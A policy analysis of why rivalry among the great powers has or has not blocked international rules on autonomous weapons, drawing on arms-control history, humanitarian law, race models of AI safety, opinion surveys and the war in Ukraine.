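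Missile talks followed a similar course. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the comparable SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which by then could count missile silos. From 1980 to 1983 the United States demanded the right to inspect, at any time, any Soviet site connected with intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. After 1985 the two sides reached the INF Treaty by settling on regular access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

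These later cases are less convincing than the test ban because relations were also improving. SALT I was part of a wider détente, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman say that Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections when they decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. A more hostile leadership might never have looked into what the generals were hiding.

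Rivalry can be a reason to make rules. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that states negotiate to reduce weapons, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three aims in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That was easier with two powers than it would be with three. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to it. Russia complained that the INF Treaty didn't restrain China. It also tested missiles that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

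### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can cheat on a ban when others cannot check its compliance. The convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

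Autonomous drones have more in common with biological weapons than with missiles in silos. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Similarly, the same drone can run autonomous or non-autonomous software. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. Daley mentions disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, and thinks the nature of biotechnology made them harder to settle. The collapse is good evidence that ordinary obstacles can stop a treaty even when great-power rivalry plays little part.

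### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The ban on blinding lasers is evidence against blaming only the CCW's procedure. The CCW's members adopted the ban by consensus in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it, even though it has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success to how little armies gave up, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which are nearly as useful. The text also defines the banned lasers by their purpose, as those "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, rather than by technical details that could soon be out of date.

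The same forum failed to ban landmines, which were more useful. When the CCW's members discussed them in 1995, only 14 countries supported a ban, and in 1996 the members adopted weaker rules that still allowed antipersonnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since 1997. In 2008, 94 countries signed a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after also negotiating outside the CCW.

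The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. These withdrawals seem to meet the tests of loss, timing and cause, and they show that fear of an enemy can lead states to abandon a rule already in force. However, the states leaving are Russia's neighbours, not the three competing powers, and landmines do not need AI.

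The failure to ban landmines in the CCW may be the best historical guide to the talks on autonomous weapons. In the mid-1990s, the great powers were on better terms than at almost any other time in the past century, but the talks still failed to produce a ban because many armies wanted to keep the weapon and the forum required consensus.

Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of dozens of such attempts suggests which limits might work for AI. States succeed most often when the weapon isn't very useful, the rule is simple, each side can see whether the other is complying, and only a few countries need to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding makes little difference. In wartime, armies hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will do the same to them. Autonomous drones do badly on nearly all of these criteria, because they are useful, many countries can build them and nobody can see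 their software. A narrower ban, for example on autonomous weapons that hunt people, would at least be simple. It might resemble the laser ban if armies had other ways to get the same result.

### How rivalry makes the obstacles worse

An obvious reply is that these obstacles are partly products of the rivalry. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. A weapon's value depends largely on the enemy it might be used against. The dispute over Taiwan, for instance, gives both Washington and Beijing reasons to want large numbers of drones, and those reasons would disappear if the dispute were settled.

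Secrecy depends on hostility too, as Coe and Vaynman's own account of Iraq illustrates. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, inspection teams had included American spies, and the office that hid his weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The same inspections would have been much less dangerous to him if Washington had not wanted to remove him. In the model, the more aggressive the inspector, the less openness the host can accept.

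Daley describes how this can get worse over time. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, so its rival becomes less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up the cycle because it helps analysts find both cheating and secrets in the same data. Daley also points out that a state expecting a decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring, since it would warn the rival and reduce the lead.

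Even the decision about how much checking is enough is partly political. Experts can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but politicians decide how much risk to accept, and they will accept less with an enemy they distrust. The gap between three inspections a year and seven partly reflected that distrust.

The reply is strong, but it does not show that a milder rivalry would produce a treaty. A period like the 1990s is a useful comparison, because the great powers were less hostile then but still kept secrets and wanted good weapons. They banned blinding lasers but kept their landmines, and the talks on inspecting biological facilities were already in trouble. Judging by that record, better relations might bring a narrow ban on some autonomous weapons but probably not a broad one.

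### How to tell the two explanations apart

One way to test whether verification is the main obstacle is to compare limits that are easy to check with limits that are not, while the rivalry stays the same. Rules on how close armed uncrewed ships may come to other vessels would be relatively easy to check. If the three powers accepted such rules but refused limits on software, much as the superpowers once banned only the nuclear tests that were easier to detect, verification would look like the main obstacle. If they refused both, the main obstacle would have to be something else, either the rivalry or the weapons' usefulness.

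How far negotiations get also helps show whether inspection is the obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that we need to ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. The British records from the 1930s that Coe and Vaynman quote show officials explicitly worrying about what inspectors would find. If governments reject a treaty on autonomous weapons before anyone has proposed inspections, the danger of inspection can hardly be their main reason, although they might expect the problem and decide not to negotiate. States also sometimes make agreements they cannot verify. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither country can check whether the other complies.

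India, Israel and Türkiye make military drones but are not competing with the United States for leadership in AI. In the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, India joined Russia in voting against the resolution, and Israel and Türkiye abstained along with China. The three countries' reluctance to support it fits the view that armies simply want to keep useful weapons. But all three have enemies of their own, so the result doesn't show how they would vote if they felt safe.

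## The view that existing law and national policy already regulate

The United States and Russia both argue that autonomous weapons are already regulated, because humanitarian law covers every weapon an army might use and each government's own rules put that law into practice. If they are right, the lack of a treaty is not in itself a loss of regulation, and the rules that competition could have displaced are mainly those that governments make for their own forces.

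### The case made by Washington and Moscow

Russia argued in a working paper for the GGE's March 2024 session that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and decide by consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists the paper among that session's papers. Russia cited the paper again in November 2026, according to JURIST.

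In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia argued that existing law already forbids using autonomous weapons indiscriminately or disproportionately. It saw no convincing reason for immediate bans or restrictions, and called even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. It said responsibility for a weapon's use lies with the official who assigns its mission and orders that use. Its list of ways to exercise human control includes limits on targets and operating time, but also better reliability and checks on how parts are manufactured, so a government could claim to control a weapon because it built the weapon well.

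The United States starts from the same law but is more open to new text. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, it called working out how humanitarian law applies critical. In 2023 a State Department spokesman said it was too early to negotiate a treaty because states still disagreed about which weapons they meant and what the problem was, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023). He said the GGE could "responsibly develop" a treaty once it had clarified the existing law. In 2024 the United States and nine allies proposed draft articles based on humanitarian law.

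The United States prefers non-binding norms partly because they can cover more than weapons. American officials worry about intelligence software that mistakes a hospital for a military base, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address. The declaration they presented in The Hague in 2023 therefore covered military AI in general. It drew on Pentagon policies, including Directive 3000.09.

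The two governments also disagree about wording. Russia accepts "human control" but rejects "meaningful human control" as political. In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. Washington argues that no single standard fits every weapon. A gun that defends a base against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) in a crowded city.

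Both governments say autonomy could also spare civilians. Russia says machines can avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The war in Ukraine gives little support to this claim. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians there in 2025 and injured 3,288, and casualties from them rose by 120% in a year, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russian operators have deliberately hunted civilians with drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. Since people chose those targets, these attacks are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. They show that human control and existing law can't protect civilians from soldiers who want to hit them, though a new treaty might not stop such soldiers either.

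### A drone near a village

Additional Protocol I sets out the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It binds China and Russia but not the United States. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also treats these rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

Suppose an officer launches an autonomous drone over a road that passes a village. For four hours, it will look for enemy vehicles and, without anyone approving the strikes, dive into any that match its target profile, a stored description of their shape, heat and speed.

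Distinction requires the officer to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A vehicle is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank generally qualifies, but a farmer's truck that soldiers have borrowed qualifies only while they are using it. Villagers may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. In the ICRC's reading, launching the drone is an indiscriminate attack if the officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, even if it happens to hit a tank.

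Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The officer has to make this comparison before launch, without knowing which vehicle the drone will hit or where. A tank might be alone on the road at 6.15 and next to the village school at 8.30. Its military value would be the same, but the expected harm would be far greater. The ICRC therefore wants the officer to make sure that every reasonably foreseeable strike in the area during the four hours would be lawful. It counts each strike as an attack that begins when the officer activates the drone, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

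The duty to take precautions requires the officer to do everything feasible to check targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The officer must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. The ICRC argues that a drone's speed does not excuse the officer from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could do the job, the officer may have to use it instead.

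But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If the enemy jams the radio link, a piloted drone may no longer be a feasible choice. The amount of human control that the law requires could then fall as jamming improves, and rise again if the army gets drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

Applied strictly, these rules would probably require the officer to shorten the flight, keep the drone away from the village and limit its targets to tanks. Washington and Moscow are therefore right that existing law imposes substantial limits.

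### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, while developing or acquiring the drone, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia have this duty as parties to the protocol. The United States has not joined, so it could relax its own reviews without breaching the protocol. Türkiye, which has not joined either, told the GGE in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

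A reviewer would need to know what the drone recognizes as a tank, how bad weather affects its sensors, and how it reacts to decoys. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain is like firing blind. It also says that a weapon that keeps learning after launch, in ways its user can't foresee, is probably unlawful under existing law. A software update that changes how the drone selects targets would require a new review.

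However, reviews cover only a weapon's normal or expected use, so a drone designed for empty desert might pass even though an officer might later launch it near a village. Russia points out that Article 36 sets no procedure for reviews and doesn't require states to publish the results. It thinks states handle reviews well enough themselves and opposes a common mandatory procedure. But without published results, other countries can't tell whether a review was thorough or even took place.

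### The unequal compliance argument

American officials also fear that a treaty would restrain only the armies that obey it. Breaking Defense described a worry in Washington that a treaty would hinder legitimate, even life-saving, uses of the technology in countries that complied. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States regularly tells the GGE that fixed standards of control could make its forces less effective against adversaries without such constraints.

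Suppose the armies on both sides of the village are bound by a treaty that requires an operator to approve every drone strike, but one secretly installs software that doesn't wait for approval. When both sides jam the radio, only the other army's drones stop attacking. Inspectors would struggle to find the banned software, for the same reasons that drones are hard to verify. An enemy that never joined the treaty would have the same advantage without needing to hide the software.

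This is a good argument against requiring approval for every strike, but a poor one against rules that put an army at little disadvantage. An army loses little by giving up a drone that its own officers can't predict, whatever the enemy does. The argument also applies to the voluntary norms that the United States prefers, since a government that keeps a pledge restrains itself just as much as one that obeys a treaty. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told Breaking Defense that any state could endorse the American declaration and then violate it with impunity.

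The argument about unequal compliance is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If the law already requires human judgement wherever it matters, a treaty that repeated the law would add no burden for an army that obeys it. Unequal compliance is therefore an objection only to rules that go further than existing law. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's opening prohibitions largely reiterated existing humanitarian law.

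This argument against a treaty depends more directly on rivalry than the others do, because a state without enemies would not mind being the only one to comply. The ICRC similarly observes that landmines are hard to eliminate because military powers don't want to give them up before potential adversaries do. But in this argument, rivalry prevents a new rule from being adopted rather than displacing an existing one. Russia's position also predates its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, since it told the GGE in 2021 that it considered existing legal regulation sufficient.

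### What general duties leave open

The ICRC agrees with the United States and Russia about much of the law, and says that rigorous weapon reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But it objects that states draw different limits from the same rules. One army's lawyers might let a drone search for targets near a village for four hours and another's for only twenty minutes, and both could say they had taken all feasible precautions.

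The law is also vague about how much human judgement is enough. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a potential target, according to the Lieber Institute. Lavender recommends targets and is not an autonomous weapon, so a person formally approved each strike. The authors think the "appropriate levels" of judgement in American policy could shrink similarly when operators face too many targets.

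Responsibility for errors is another gap. Suppose the army has tested the drone properly and reviewers have approved it, but it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Russia would hold the official who ordered the mission responsible. The United States says responsibility stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. But a war crime usually requires someone to have intended the harm or knowingly risked it, and perhaps nobody did. The state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS told states to ensure individual accountability through a chain of command, but it did not specify who would answer for such a mistake. A treaty would need more precise wording to close the gap.

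At the November 2026 conference, JURIST reports, most participating governments argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

### The two-tier proposal

Many of these governments want a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Brazil endorsed this approach on behalf of 39 parties to the CCW in August 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

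Which weapons fall into each tier matters more than the structure. The December 2025 draft banned the use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other weapons, it said states "should" ensure human judgement and control. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban all unpredictable weapons and the targeting of people. It would allow other weapons only against objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present.

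Under the ICRC's version, the officer could launch the drone only if there were no civilians in its area of operation. This rule is much easier to apply than a proportionality assessment of every possible strike, but it would rule out many attacks, because armies often fight in and around towns. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC answers that armies already use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians and under human supervision. It also warns that new offensive weapons are eroding these habits. Armies would therefore give up less by accepting the rule now than after they come to rely on such weapons.

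Brazil spoke for a group of countries that included Finland and Norway, which border Russia, and Pakistan, India's rival. Finland had announced its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty because of the Russian threat, but it was still willing to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A dangerous neighbour evidently doesn't always make a government refuse talks. Supporting talks in the CCW carries little risk for Finland, though, because Russia can block any protocol that might otherwise bind Finland but not Russia.

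### Facts that could decide between the three views

Part of the disagreement is about whether competition lowers safety. People who blame rivalry for the lack of rules expect states to test less or give up human control when they fear falling behind. If states keep their safeguards under that pressure, this explanation is much weaker.

The view that existing law and national policy already regulate military AI holds only if governments have kept to their national rules, because a rule that a ministry drops when it becomes inconvenient is a poor substitute for a treaty. This is especially important in the United States, where weapon reviews depend on the government's own policy.

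It also matters whether governments oppose new rules because of their rivals. A government might vote against a treaty because it fears China, wants to keep a useful weapon or sincerely considers existing law sufficient, and observers could not tell which from the vote alone.

Rivals may still be able to agree on narrower limits. If they refuse even limits that are easy to check and would require them to give up little, and relations have worsened since they last accepted something similar, rivalry becomes a more likely explanation for their refusal.

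## Does competition make states accept less safety?

Rivalry would presumably displace rules on military AI by making governments accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Governments rarely disclose which tests they skipped, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from mathematical models, surveys of citizens, simulation games and the war in Ukraine.

### A race in which safety costs speed

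*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

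A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is than the team's own. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means capabilities differ so much that a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. In a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and no team can do better by changing its own choice. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so a win is better by *se*, and the team can expect to gain ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with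 probability 1/*n*, and its AI would then be less safe than before. That costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least *ne*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Three teams choose 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing from speed. Two teams also choose complete safety if enmity falls to 1/2, so halving enmity between two rivals has the same effect on safety here as removing one of them.

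With the same numbers, an agreement would be attractive but hard to keep. When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each of the two teams expects a payoff of 1/4, because it has a half chance of winning and, if it wins, a half chance that its AI works. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would double to 1/2. A team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82, however, would win two-thirds of the time and expect 0.54. Someone would therefore have to check that both kept the promise, but Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that checking military software may reveal more than a state can safely show.

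Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that rivals can sometimes keep a bargain without an outside enforcer. In their model, the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

If its assumptions hold, the formula shows that sensible governments that all fear a disaster could still end up with much less safety than any of them wants. It can't predict how many tests Washington or Beijing will skip, because nobody knows the value of *e* for them.

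### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The team behind considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping its safety to 0. The leader will then lose if its own safety level is above 0.2. With a lead of 1 or more, it could choose complete safety and still win. The danger therefore comes from close races, which teams can't recognize if they know nothing about their capabilities.

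When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are more careful. A reckless winner is then likely only if every team happens to be weak. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
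| 1 | 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. If each side already knows its own capability, learning the rival's as well can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on the enmity between them and how much capability matters.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. When decisiveness is low, the weaker of two states often wins by luck, and neither has much reason to sacrifice safety for a slightly better score. As decisiveness rises, the danger usually rises. In one of their simulations, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete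 less.

American missile policy in the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate the opposite danger, that of openness. The satellite's launch showed publicly how close the race was, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme he had allowed to drift. In both cases a government sped up because of a rival. The cases are weaker evidence that it cut safety, because the account gives no figures for accidents or skipped tests.

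Being behind can also make a state reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between a leading state and one trying to catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is too weak to have much chance of winning, it doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it accepts less safety for a chance to win, and the shared danger falls once it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse for teams that know each other's capabilities. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar worry about nuclear weapons. They suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

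Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. An army might keep a drone swarm in storage because using it would carry a one-in-four chance of disaster. If engineers halved that risk, the army might send the swarm to the front, raising the chance of disaster from zero to one in eight. Economists call this risk compensation. Better safety research is therefore not a substitute for a rule about when an army may use a weapon.

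### How well the models fit weapons

The models best fit a race for superintelligence, in which the first country to succeed might gain a lasting advantage over all the others. Most military AI is different, because an army that gets better target recognition this year may lose its lead next year, and having the lead doesn't force its rival to surrender. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states developing a new fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because losing would be only slightly worse than winning (*e* is low in the model). But they also expect small leads to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, which would increase the temptation to cut corners. Whether an army would be careless to get a slightly better drone depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has the numbers needed to work that out with the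 model.

Each army also deploys its own weapons, whether or not it finishes first, and any of them can fail. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states chose less safety when the risk depended on the loser's choices as well as the winner's, because each controlled only part of the danger and got only part of the benefit of its own care. This matters more as more armies deploy autonomous weapons.

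The models assume that a disaster harms every side, so they overstate how much competition reduces the safety of ordinary weapons. A drone that attacks its own side's trucks helps the enemy. Take Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, but suppose that a failure hurts only the winner and leaves the loser as well off as if it had won itself. Winning is still worth *s*, the safety level, but losing is now worth 1 − *s*, because the rival's weapon might fail. Winning is therefore better by 2*s* − 1. Setting that equal to 1/2, the chance that the team would have won anyway, gives a safety level of 3/4, compared with 1/2 in the original model. Competition therefore reduces safety by half as much as in the original.

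Neither team in that calculation cares about civilians. An army has a strong reason to fix a drone that kills its own soldiers and a weaker reason to fix one that sometimes mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one. Competition might therefore leave reliability largely intact while weakening the precautions that protect civilians. Self-interest doesn't fully protect soldiers either, as the skipped tests of the V-22 Osprey showed.

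Another assumption in the models is that more safety always means less speed. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* units, instead of by one as in the original model, the same steps give *s* = μ/(*kne*). With *k* = 1/2, two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 choose complete safety. The right value of *k* depends on the precaution. Training a recognition program on pictures taken in fog takes time but makes the program both safer and more effective, so *k* could be close to zero or even negative once the training is done. Waiting for an officer to approve each shot takes seconds in every fight and doesn't improve the drone's aim. The models' pessimistic conclusion about safety therefore applies more to human control than to technical reliability.

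The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a common but ambiguous example in this literature. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, Trinity. The Americans accepted the risk partly because they feared a German bomb. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The race explains the hurry of 1942 much better than the decision to go ahead in 1945, when the United States was still at war with Japan but was not racing it for the bomb.

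### Surveys and simulation games

Surveys can test whether people become more willing to accept a weapon when they hear that others are building it. The debate began with a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. She describes the survey in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016).

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how firm that opposition was. Some respondents read about situations where the weapons would be useful, for example because they protected American troops or worked better than the alternatives, and others did not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms disappeared once they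 heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying such weapons.

Carpenter objected that the scenarios all favoured autonomous weapons. In a reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz agreed that no scenario made them definitely worse than other weapons, and suspected that including one would have increased opposition. The respondents were also a convenience sample, not a representative one. The experiment shows that opinion can change, but gives little indication of where it would settle after a debate in which both sides were heard.

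Later surveys indicate the size of the effect. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey by West in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but their opinions changed if they believed that another country was working on them. The 15-point rise in West's survey still left support below a majority, but a rise of that size could turn a minority view into a majority one on a closely divided question.

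*AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, is more useful for deciding whether rivalry displaces rules, because it also measured support for limits. Respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, but also when they learned that allies were. An ally's weapons are no threat, so part of the effect may come from a feeling that such weapons are becoming normal. Competition from other countries made no difference to support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can evidently want their army to have a weapon and also want a treaty that restricts it, which is roughly how the superpowers treated missiles during the Cold War.

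Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than on how reliable the weapon is. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was highest in China, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. But both kinds of enemy were hostile, so the experiment did not compare rivalry with peace.

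*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States but not Russia. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use of military AI in every country. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI, and so were Europeans who distrusted Russia. The strongest predictor of support, though, was the belief that AI is beneficial. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought it would be risky for their country to go without such a dangerous technology. These are correlations, so they don't show that a worsening rivalry would change people's views.

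Surveys about AI in general suggest that the arms race frame is less persuasive as an argument against regulation, although Americans do care about leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found a partisan divide by June 2026, when 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership important.

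In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (April 2026), Change Research asked what people would give up for that lead, which RAND did not. Most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. A poll reported in March by Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, had a similar result, but an artists' campaign for copyright protection commissioned it. In an experiment across seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people on average chose safety over innovation and international regulation over national.

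Citizens answer survey questions without secret intelligence and without facing the consequences of their answers. An official who will be blamed for a lost war may weigh safety quite differently. Surveys are therefore better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of what officials would choose. The US government can apparently win support for autonomous weapons by pointing to China, but it doesn't have to fear that the public will reject negotiated limits because of China. If Washington rejects limits, public opinion is a poor explanation. Polls are much less informative about Beijing and Moscow, where voters can't remove the leaders who make these decisions.

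Simulation games come somewhat closer to how officials decide, because each player has to respond to the others. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing increasingly powerful AI. Its facilitators, drawing on 43 games over four years, reported in 2024 that races were destabilizing. Players also made international agreements, though these were not always robust. The games suggest that rivals can negotiate while they compete, and that their agreements can fail after they are signed.

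Simulation games don't show how often real governments would race, because the designers decide what speed and safety are worth, the players know the game will end in a few hours, and nobody dies if they choose badly. To measure the effect of rivalry, the facilitators would have to run the same game many times, randomly assigning players to be friendly or hostile. Games are more useful for revealing moves that planners had overlooked.

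### The pressure to automate in Ukraine

In Ukraine, an army that limited autonomy would be at a real disadvantage. Both armies jam radio signals, and a drone that loses contact with its operator usually misses unless it can finish the attack alone. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as an important part of Ukraine's defence and a source of tactical advantage. "We strive for full autonomy," Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told the Guardian, according to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay adds that the battlefield is not yet fully autonomous, though Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges that the change to fully autonomous forces is being actively pursued.

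This is better evidence of pressure than any survey, because an army that chooses wrongly loses soldiers and territory. The pressure is specifically to use drones that still work when their radio links are jammed, and autonomy is only one way to achieve that. Russia's fibre-optic drones also work without a radio link, and they keep an operator in control until impact, though the cable limits where they can go.

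Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further, using the war to illustrate how quickly competition can override attempts at governance. He argues that AI development can be a trap in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. His evidence from the war is that both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international dialogue on weapons.

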